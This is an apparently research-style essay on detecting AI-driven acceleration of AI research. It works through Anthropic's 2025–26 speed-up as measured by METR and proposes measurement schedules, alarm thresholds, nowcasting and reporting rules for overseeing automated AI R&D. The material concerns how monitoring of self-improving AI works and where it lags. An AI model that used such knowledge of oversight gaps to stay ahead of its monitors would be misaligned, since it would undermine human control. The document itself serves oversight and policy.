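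Anthropic's policy is the exception because one of its thresholds is whether AI has compressed two years of progress into one. To judge that, the company needs some estimate of the pace of progress. The policy doesn't prescribe an index, though, and Anthropic can change its own rules.

The policy allows both quarterly and half-yearly reports, and the choice affects whether a warning comes early enough. Suppose each report comes out a month after its data end, one further report confirms the change, and the response takes three months. By the earlier formula, the total is 10 months with quarterly reports and 16 with half-yearly ones, so only quarterly reports would be fast enough for a warning window of 12 months.

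## A worked case: the acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic published two risk reports in 2026, one in February and one in August. METR later estimated that the company's progress had already sped up in October 2025. The first independent finding that the pace had doubled became public on 5 November 2026, about 13 months after the change. Enough dates are public to account for the delay.

| Date | Event | What outsiders learned about the pace |
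|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The acceleration begins, by METR's later estimate | Nothing |
| February 2026 | First risk report | Anthropic rates the risk from automated research "very low" |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 1.86 or 4.28 times the old pace, depending on the break date |
| 8 May | METR reviews the February report | METR accepts the conclusion but finds the evidence inadequate |
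| 14 August | Second risk report, on models as of 15 July | Faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| 22 September | System card (technical document) for Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| October | System card for Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| 2 November | Anthropic amends its stock-market filing | It "may imminently meet" its threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment and a second review | About 1.9 times |
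| 10 November | Anthropic amends the filing again | It has met the threshold |

### What a slope ratio measures

Most of the speed-ups in the table are ratios of slopes on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. An analyst plots the company's best models by date, fits one line to the models before a chosen break and another to those after it, and calculates

$\text{slope ratio} = \frac{\text{points per year after the break}}{\text{points per year before the break}}$.

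If the index rose by 15 points a year before October 2025 and by 28.5 points a year afterwards, its pace increased by a factor of 1.9. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying, more simply, that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

A slope ratio, unlike a ratio of two scores, is unaffected by the index's arbitrary zero point and unit, but it does depend on whether a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. If the AECI exaggerated the differences between the strongest models by a factor of 1.9, steady progress would produce METR's figure.

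### What outsiders could tell before August

In the February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR found the survey too small and its questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a key field.

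METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before automating it fully. This seems to have been happening already. When METR published its objection in May, the acceleration had been under way for about seven months. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and Anthropic had announced the stronger Mythos Preview a month earlier.

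Outsiders had little other evidence. The slope ratios for Mythos Preview were based on a single new model, so Todd thought it was too early to say whether progress had sped up.

In July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried a different approach. Anthropic had said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) put this figure into several standard economic models, assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before. In all of them, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed. The estimate also measures researchers' output, which grows faster than the models improve. By Cotra's square rule, doubling effective labour makes the search for better algorithms only about 1.4 times as fast.

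### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, covering 24 February to 15 July according to Enterprise DNA's *Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, says it did so with noticeably less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated. Its case for the low rating therefore depended more on estimates of how fast AI was progressing.

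The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

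METR published its review of the August report on 5 November, together with its own assessment. In the review, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The public statement was literally correct, since 1.97 is less than two, but nobody can measure the pace that precisely. On an index that used to rise by 15 points a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is less than half a point a year, while a single model's score can easily be off by two points. A reader of the public version couldn't tell whether Anthropic's estimate was 1.2 or 1.97, which is a big difference to someone watching a threshold at two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

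Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would justify saying that the company leaned towards "less than two", but not leaving out that it found the opposite plausible.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the Trust did not request one in August. Outsiders learned about the private version because Anthropic had invited METR in.

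### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had access from 12 August to 29 October. As Mowshowitz lists it, the material included:

- benchmark and AECI scores for internal models
- data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency
- headcount, and records of which staff had contributed to progress
- staff surveys and spending on AI agents
- about 15 interviews with key employees, which excluded some particularly sensitive topics

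Anthropic turned down a few requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on the company's scores for them.

METR estimated that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

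METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but called this estimate subjective and very uncertain. At a speed-up of 1.9, the extra progress is 0.9 times the old rate, and AI's 80 percent share of that is 0.72. On this estimate, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, and all other causes together would have made it about 1.2 times as fast.

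Causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Brinsa reports that one employee named hiring as probably the biggest factor. But another said that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more with AI. The timing also fits an AI explanation, since Rodriguez notes that the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours.

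The most dramatic figure, and the weakest, comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was double what they had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

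### How three unreleased models changed the estimate

METR's report calls the three unreleased models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Outsiders knew about Model 2 from the August risk report, which described it as more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

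These models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9 and helped distinguish a lasting acceleration from a one-time jump. If the pace rose from 15 to 28.5 points a year at the start of October 2025, Anthropic's best model would have been about seven points above the old trend when the company announced Mythos Preview six months later. A one-time jump of seven points would have produced the same score.

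The two explanations diverge only afterwards. A company on the faster trend would be almost 11 points above the old line by mid-July and more than 13 points above it by October. After a one-time jump, it would still be seven points above. The gap is nearly four points in July and more than six in October. With noise of about two points per model, Model 2 alone would have been a strong hint, and all three together would be fairly good evidence.

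METR had to decide when each model counted as finished. For unreleased models, it used the date when most employees got access. Such choices affect the slope. If an analyst dated older models by public release and the newest ones by internal access, and internal access came three months before release, 15 months of progress would appear to take 12. The new slope would then look 25% steeper than it was.

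### Where the 13 months went

The calculation below puts the start of the acceleration at 1 October 2025. METR published its findings 400 days later. Of those 400 days, 287 came before the 15 July cut-off of the August risk report and 113 came after it.

The earlier formula for a change of slope shows how much of the 287 days was needed to detect the acceleration statistically. Anthropic's top line advanced about every ten weeks. At that rate, with noise of two points and an acceleration from 15 to 28.5 points a year, the typical detection delay is about 4.4 months. The Mythos result made it necessary to allow for a possible jump, which raises the delay to seven months. An analyst inside the company could therefore have expected to establish the acceleration around the beginning of May 2026.

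| Stage | Dates | Days | Type of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough models come out to detect the change | 1 October 2025 to early May 2026 | about 214 | Detection |
| Anthropic's next risk report reaches its data cut-off | early May to 15 July | about 73 | Update interval |
| Anthropic publishes the report | 15 July to 14 August | 30 | Reporting |
| METR completes its work at the company | 14 August to 29 October | 76 | Access |
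| METR publishes | 29 October to 5 November | 7 | Reporting |

Detection takes up a little more than half of the total, and ordinary reporting takes only 37 days. Even if Anthropic had published its August report the day after the cut-off, the independent finding would still have taken a year.

The split between detection and update interval depends on the assumed noise, so it could easily be off by a month or two. The dates from 15 July onward are much firmer. "Access" is also a rough label for 76 days in which METR did a lot of analysis and Anthropic finished training more models, and some of that work improved the evidence.

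Anthropic began arranging METR's access well before 12 August. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish says the company started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. So Anthropic suspected an acceleration while outsiders were still arguing about one data point. If METR had already had access in May, most of the last 186 days of delay might have been avoided.

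A doubled pace would shorten the doubling time of METR's time horizon from four months to roughly two. Over 113 days, the time horizon would then grow 3.6-fold instead of 1.9-fold. If governments or the company then need three months to respond, the whole sequence takes about 16 months, which is longer than a 12-month warning window.

The public did get some warning earlier. After ten and a half months, the August report said that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and before twelve months had passed, the Opus 5.5 system card gave a lower estimate of 1.5 times. But both were the company's own claims, and the August report gave no number that could be compared with the threshold.

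### How far to trust the factor of two

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give speed-ups between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR said that most of them fit the data about equally well. The problem is that a point may not mean the same everywhere on the scale, and adding more models of the same kind would not solve it. The estimate is less sensitive to other choices. Rodriguez reports that when METR tried different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, almost every version gave a speed-up near two.

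Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of the speed-up falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. One possible reason is that Anthropic had been progressing unusually slowly before October 2025 and then caught up. For example, if its old pace had been 18 points a year instead of 15, a new pace of 28.5 would be a speed-up of only 1.6. Another is that Anthropic had tuned its models to the benchmarks less than its rivals had. Tadepalli checked the catching-up explanation against public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by that result.

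Toby Ord also gets 1.4, but by a different method. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. If the fit includes that jump, the remaining trend is only about 1.4 times as steep as before. METR's finding on compute doesn't fully rule out this explanation, because compute can grow at the same average rate as before and still arrive in one large step, which would raise the ability of one model and everything built on it.

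Ord's reading still includes an acceleration, but it is much harder to establish. By the formula above, detecting a rise from 15 to 21 points a year takes about twelve months if there may also have been a jump, and METR had only about twelve months of data. From the public scores alone, some acceleration looks likely, and a doubling is one of several plausible sizes for it.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic had not redacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That justifies putting more weight on a doubling than the scores alone would, but only if we trust METR's judgement. Even with the full evidence, METR's team was not unanimous. According to METR's summary, reposted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer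 schneller voran*, researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine the evidence.

Anthropic does not pay METR for this work, though METR accepts access and free use of models from the companies it evaluates. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. The second reason has some merit, since publishing ways to speed up research could leave everyone with less warning. It applies less clearly to evidence of how much faster the research had become.

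The AECI mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so the finding may not extend to work that needs judgement, and METR's figure could be too high. There is also some evidence that it could be too low, because an index can completely miss some kinds of progress. METR points out that AI scores in mathematics were not rising much faster than before, even though AI systems had begun to solve problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

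The estimate may also be out of date if the pace is still rising, because a slope over twelve months gives the average pace for that period. Suppose Anthropic's pace rose evenly from the old rate in October 2025 and averaged 1.9 times that rate over the following year. By October 2026 it would have reached 2.8 times the old rate. METR saw signs that some growth rates had increased again recently, but twelve months of noisy scores aren't enough to distinguish a sudden doubling of the pace from a steady rise.

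### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes *or expects* overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speed-up, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

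People could accept METR's numbers and still disagree about whether this definition is met. METR compared the new pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic sustained a faster pace at some earlier point, the threshold under its policy would be higher. AI may also have contributed to research during part of METR's baseline period, which would make the baseline too fast and the true speed-up larger than METR measured. Because the policy uses the word "expect", the company can also meet the condition before it has measured a doubling.

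In its August report, Anthropic said that it had not crossed the threshold. Its stock-market filing became public on 26 October, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, and the amended version of 2 November contained the phrase "may imminently meet". On 6 November, Cotra concluded from METR's public report and the policy that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold.

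Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). In the model's system card, the company said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November it amended the filing to say "we have met this threshold". Both statements can be true, despite seeming to conflict. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the card concerns one model, while the filing concerns the company's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models.

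Cotra's reading of the policy therefore prevailed within a week, though Anthropic did not say that it had measured a doubling. Anthropic could also have relied on its expectations in August, when its central estimate was just below two, it thought the true value could plausibly be higher, and it had just finished training a stronger model. The case for declaring the threshold met was weaker then than in November, because Models 3 and 4 did not exist yet and the company thought its estimate was probably too high. But a condition that includes expectations can give early warning only if the company uses it while the measurements are still ambiguous.

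The late decision also left less time to respond. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic planned to have much stronger protection against theft of its models, and monitoring of all its AI development, in place by the time it reached the threshold. When it announced that it had reached the threshold, it said only that it was evaluating the implications.

For a few weeks, the stock-market filing was the fastest source of information about the threshold. Amendments came out on 2 and 10 November, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November. But the share sale set this schedule. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* gave 19 November as the planned first day of trading, after which Anthropic would have no more reason to amend the prospectus every week.

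On the day METR published, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against the policy and what new security measures it was taking. That analysis could clarify which baseline the company uses and when it first expected a doubling. It is less likely to show how much of the speed-up comes from AI, because McCandlish said in the same statement that it would be wrong to share exactly what drives the speed-up.

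## How to set a measurement schedule that keeps pace

By the estimate above, an analyst inside Anthropic could have established the acceleration in early May 2026, six months before METR published its finding. A better schedule could remove most of such a delay. The schedule has to suit the fastest pace that might occur, because there may be no time to redesign it once progress speeds up.

### Work back from the fastest plausible pace

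Suppose the true value may exceed the latest figure by at most a factor of *G*. With a doubling time of *D*, the longest tolerable age is

$L + C = D \log_2 G$.

The fastest of the five reference doubling times is one month. If *G* is 2, no figure can be more than a month old, so a company could publish every two weeks with a two-week delay. This is realistic for numbers it can calculate automatically from its own records, such as how often AI agents complete research tasks.

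Monthly testing is too frequent for a full evaluation like METR's, which usually takes at least one to two weeks. Testing five companies' best models every month would mean 60 evaluations a year, or 60 to 120 weeks of work for a team that does one at a time. An evaluator with less money could accept hidden growth of up to a factor of four, test every six weeks and publish two weeks later. If the doubling time turned out to be two months, hidden growth would not exceed a factor of two.

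The schedule also has to fit the warning window. Suppose the window is 12 months and the response takes three months. In the earlier ECI example, the pace doubles and a new model arrives every seven weeks. An analyst who allows for a jump then needs about eight months to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the change, which leaves less than one month for the reporting delay.

### Let progress trigger the measurement

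If evaluators test on a fixed schedule, an important new model may go untested for weeks. They could instead start a test when a company gives most of its staff a new model, or when a capability index has risen by a set amount since the last full test.

At about five ECI points per doubling, a rise of 2.5 points is half a doubling. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index rises by 16.4 points a year, so testing after each 2.5-point rise would mean a test about every eight weeks. At 60 points a year, it would mean one every 15 days. Testing would speed up with progress, even before anyone noticed a change of pace.

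To detect when the index has risen, the company could run a short automatic test on every internal version and use the result only to decide when the next full evaluation is due. If each score has an error of 2 points, a model no better than the last one has a 19 percent chance of appearing at least 2.5 points better. That mistake would lead to only one unnecessary evaluation. A five-point trigger would reduce the chance to 4 percent, but a whole doubling would pass between full evaluations.

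A calendar limit is still useful as a backstop, because better tools or more agents can speed up research without a new model. Measuring the rise from the last full test prevents a company from avoiding the trigger by improving its models in many small steps.

Some researchers doubt that any fixed trigger can capture the danger. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote one from a survey of 25: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. This is a good reason to be careful with rules that would halt research automatically, but it matters less for a rule that only starts a measurement.

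Sarma and colleagues suggest two other triggers that could make governments reconsider their plans: AI systems independently completing software projects that take several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than 50 percent of AI research. If Anthropic's "leads" level counts as substantial automation, the extrapolation from its August figure would put the company past 50 percent by late October 2026. People outside the company can't tell whether that happened without a newer figure.

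### Publish a quick estimate, then revise it

An evaluator can publish a provisional result from some of the tasks within days and replace it when the rest are finished. METR's correction in March 2026 lowered some time horizons by up to 20 percent, which is about 1.3 months of growth if time horizons double every four months. A provisional figure with an error that large is therefore about as useful as an exact figure that is five or six weeks older.

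Quick estimates should not permanently replace full ones. Suppose the 2 points of noise in an ECI score consist of 1.5 points from differences between models and 1.3 from the limited number of tasks. Using a quarter of the tasks doubles the task noise and raises the total to about 3 points. The typical delay in detecting a doubled pace then grows from 3.7 months to 4.9, an increase much larger than the time saved by publishing sooner. If the evaluator later runs the remaining tasks for the older results, however, only the newest reading has the extra noise.

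Evaluators should also keep every earlier version of a figure available, with the reason for each change, so that nobody mistakes a correction for progress.

### Keep harder tasks in reserve

The reserve has to last until the next set of tasks is ready. METR took ten months to publish its first enlarged set. In ten months, a 40-hour horizon would grow to about 226 hours if it doubled every four months, and to 1,280 hours, or 32 working weeks, if it doubled every two. No evaluator can time people on many tasks of that length. Building tasks continuously and adding some every month or two would require a much smaller reserve.

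Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with new questions every month, tests that a program generates when the model takes them, and private tests with strict access rules. These designs make it harder for companies to train on the answers. They help against saturation only if the new questions are also harder. Some old questions have to stay in use to link the old scale with the new one.

Survey questions can saturate too. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI's safety framework, which has a "High" threshold for AI that helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers at OpenAI preferred the latest internal model to such an engineer equipped with a 2024 model. The result is useful for judging that threshold, but the question has almost no room left to show further progress. In two separate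 questions, OpenAI also asked staff how much of their team's computing power or headcount they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 30 percent of computing power and 40 percent of headcount, so both can still rise.

### Set the alarm below the danger level

Suppose a government wants to act when an indicator reaches a value of *X*, but its data may be up to *A* months old. By the earlier formula for hidden growth, the true value could then be $2^{A/D}$ times the latest reading. To act in time, the government has to raise the alarm when the reading reaches

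$\frac{X}{2^{A/D}}$.

With data up to six months old and a four-month doubling time, the divisor is 2 to the power 1.5, or about 2.8. If *X* is a time horizon of 160 hours, or four working weeks, the alarm level is 57 hours. If responding takes a further three months, the alarm level drops to 34 hours, which GPT-6 Astra has already passed with a time horizon of about 40 hours.

The table shows the alarm level as a percentage of *X*, without any response time.

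| Greatest age of the data | Doubling every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 84 | 71 | 50 |
| 3 months | 59 | 35 | 12.5 |
| 6 months | 35 | 12.5 | 1.6 |
| 18 months | 4.4 | 0.2 | 0.0004 |

For an index in points, or a threshold for the pace of progress such as Anthropic's factor of two, the possible rise has to be subtracted from the threshold instead. If the company's pace rose evenly to 2.8 times the old rate within a year, it rose by 0.15 a month. A quarterly report with a one-month delay can be four months old before the next one appears. The pace could rise by 0.6 in that time, so the alarm level would be 2 minus 0.6, or 1.4. Anthropic's private estimate in August, just below two, was well above that.

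A lower alarm level causes more false alarms. Some happen because growth slows or stops after the reading passes *X*/2.8, in which case the indicator may reach *X* much later than expected, or never.

Noise can also cause false alarms. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a standard error of about 0.9 doublings. If the true value is one doubling below an alarm level of *X*/2.8, an error of that size gives each reading a 14 percent chance of setting off the alarm. Over six independent readings at that value, at least one false alarm is more likely than not. If the alarm level were *X*, the same true value would give each reading a 0.4 percent chance.

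Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what an alarm triggers. If the burden of an action is a twentieth of the harm it would prevent, the action is worth taking when the danger is more than 5 percent likely. The first alarm could therefore trigger an extra evaluation and an alert to officials, with more burdensome measures held back until the alarm is confirmed.

### Estimate the present from partial data

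Nowcasting means estimating the present from recent but incomplete data. Economists do it because the first official estimate of a quarter's US output comes out about a month after the quarter ends. In the meantime, they use monthly data such as retail sales and employment. When a new figure differs from their model's forecast, they adjust their estimate of output according to how closely that indicator and output have moved together in the past.

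Epidemiologists have a different problem, since reports of recent infections are still arriving. If 40 percent of cases usually reach the health authority within three days, and it has received reports of 200 cases from three days ago, it can estimate a final count of 500. This works as long as reporting delays stay the same.

A nowcast of METR's time horizon could begin with the last reliable value *h*, extend the trend over the *a* months since then, and correct it with a faster indicator *s*:

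$\log_2 h_{\text{now}} = \log_2 h + \frac{a}{D} + w(s_{\text{observed}} - s_{\text{expected}})$.

The weight *w*, estimated from past data, is the number of doublings of the horizon that correspond to one unit of surprise in *s*. For example, if the horizon was measured at 40 hours three months ago and doubles every four months, the current estimate is 67 hours. If agents' success rate in the company is ten percentage points higher than expected, and a ten-point surprise has usually corresponded to half a doubling, the estimate rises to 95 hours.

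A real nowcast would need several years of dated readings of both indicators, with consistent definitions and all earlier versions. Those data hardly exist. OpenAI has published success rates for less than a year. It has tracked the number of experiments per active researcher since January 2025, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), but even that period includes few major models from which to estimate a weight. OpenAI also notes that the rise in experiments coincided with more computing power, so the number does not isolate the effect of AI.

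The past relationship that a nowcast relies on could also break down during an acceleration. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues warn that research could be mostly automated but still depend on one human task. Automating that last task might greatly speed up progress while barely changing the measures of automation, so a nowcast based on those measures would miss the speedup. A nowcast can also overestimate. In the winter of 2012–13, Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from internet searches, predicted about twice as many doctor's visits for flu-like illness as US health authorities recorded.

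Because of these problems, a nowcast can't establish an acceleration by itself, but it could still trigger an early evaluation. Sarma and colleagues recommend similar real-time monitoring, which they compare to quantitative finance. They want it to detect sudden breaks as well as extend trends.

### Proposals for reporting

Researchers and companies have proposed many indicators but said much less about how often to publish them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, has the fullest list. It describes 14 measures and rates how practical and how sensitive each one is. Staff surveys are easy to run and reveal little to competitors. The share of research spending that goes to computing is also easy to calculate, but it can rise just because a company starts a larger training run. A breakdown of how a company uses its computing power is more informative but much more sensitive.

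In their September paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) want governments to consider mandatory, standardised reports on the extent of automation, the pace of progress, and how people oversee the work. The co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

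The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, asks companies to publish similar information voluntarily, including the gap between their internal and public models. It opposes requiring this by law and would limit mandatory public disclosure to matters such as risk management. OpenAI, by contrast, wants public reporting to be mandatory.

| Proposal | Content | Frequency | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
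| Chan and colleagues, March 2026 | 14 measures of automation and its effects | Surveys at a "regular cadence"; some at each major decision | Governments in confidence, auditors and, for less sensitive data, the public |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Automation, pace and oversight | No interval | Governments and outside auditors |
| IFP | Five categories, from AI capabilities to risk management | No interval | Mainly the public |
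| FRONTIER Act, a US bill of July 2026 | Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Periodic; incidents within 72 hours | US Department of Commerce, in confidence |
| OpenAI | Indicators of recursive self-improvement | Two voluntary reports so far, 73 days apart | The public |

If a rule sets no interval, a company could comply with a duty to report "regularly" by publishing once a year, which is too slow at any of the faster reference speeds. A better rule would require companies to report after a set rise in capability, and to publish the figures that are easy to calculate at least once a month.

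A second US bill comes closer to a progress-based trigger. As IFP describes it, the AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026 would require a report on an internal model that has shown, without prompting, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. A single report would give early warning of a new ability but would not show how the pace changes afterwards.

### Fast confidential reports and slower public ones

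Companies can send a government figures about unreleased models within days because they don't have to remove everything a competitor could use. But only a few officials might see the warning, and they might lack the staff to judge it or the will to act. IFP recommends giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year and a direct line to senior officials.

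Published figures take longer to prepare, but many more people can find errors in them. OpenAI argues that society can only govern AI democratically if the public understands how the most capable systems are developing inside AI companies. IFP thinks concerns about commercial secrecy are manageable because the leading companies already know most of the general technical facts about one another's work, though it makes an exception for some details of new breakthroughs.

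A company could report the same figures to the government and its auditors within a week and to the public four weeks later. At a two-month doubling time, the public would not see about 38 percent growth during those four weeks, but this delay is small compared with the long gaps between today's reports. A fixed publication date would also make it harder for officials or the company to suppress an inconvenient figure.

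Another compromise is to publish an industry average. This protects individual companies but makes a change at any one of them harder to detect. If one of four companies doubles its pace, the average rises by only a quarter. Averaging also halves the noise if the companies' errors are independent, but detecting the change still takes about 59 percent longer than it would from that company's own data. It would be better to publish the fastest pace among the companies without naming the company.

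Chan and colleagues think companies could also understate their progress for fear of government intervention. Evaluators who work permanently inside the company could catch this, and would not have to negotiate access each time. The September paper by Chan and colleagues compares such evaluators to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors, while IFP wants to place government staff inside the companies. Permanent access does little for early warning if the company can veto publication, so evaluators need the right to publish at least the estimated pace of progress and its uncertainty.

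Bodkin and colleagues criticise existing measures because nobody has said which values should lead to action. Their embedded auditors would instead pick important pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If those people didn't understand the work well enough, they would have to stop developing it until they did. A rising failure rate could show that people were losing track of progress, though the audits don't measure its pace.

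### Better data may not settle the disagreement

Toner and colleagues raise a more basic objection in their report on the 2025 workshop at Georgetown. Experts who expect an intelligence explosion and experts who expect a plateau make different assumptions about how AI research works. New data "may be insufficient to resolve conflicting perspectives" because both sides can explain the same result. If agents complete half of a company's research tasks, one side will see evidence that AI is increasingly speeding up its own development, while the other will conclude that agents have done the easier half of the work.

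The objection is right about forecasts, but a warning requires less agreement, because people can accept that the pace of progress has doubled without agreeing on where it will lead. Toner and colleagues themselves conclude that better indicators would be valuable.

Agreeing on a response in advance can also help. IFP points out that people who disagree about how far automation will go may still accept the same threshold. Someone who expects progress to level off gives up little by agreeing to measures that would apply only if it doesn't. But both sides have to agree before the measurement is taken, while neither knows whether the threshold will be crossed.

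### Slow the process instead

If measurements can't keep up with AI research, governments or companies could slow the research. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Bodkin and colleagues mention a more specific proposal by Lifland and others to require a waiting period before a new model is used for AI research.

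Suppose each generation of models takes *g* months to develop and brings *k* doublings. A wait of *w* months before the new model can help build the next one changes the doubling time to about

$D = \frac{g + w}{k}$.

If each generation takes three months to develop and brings three doublings, progress doubles every month. Adding a three-month wait to each generation would lengthen the doubling time to two months and double the longest tolerable age of an indicator. The wait would also set a minimum time between generations, however fast development becomes. In practice the slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model.

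A company might also use the extra time to make a bigger jump in capabilities. If each generation then brought six doublings, the doubling time would be back to one month. In their September paper, Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period, which would prevent this. But such a limit depends on a good capability index, so it has the noise and saturation problems that a wait avoids.

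Slowing research would delay useful discoveries, and a company or country that slowed down alone could fall behind. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse the power to slow research by holding back everyone except a favoured company. IFP would rather prepare conditional measures that move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work and practical applications. It thinks AI could still improve much faster than today under this policy.

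If companies had to wait three months before using a new model in their own research, but could release it to customers during that time, evaluators could publish its scores before it had sped up any research. The other measures don't offer this advantage. Compliance would also be easier to check than the pace of progress, since an embedded evaluator would mainly need to know which models the company's research agents were running and when they started using each one.
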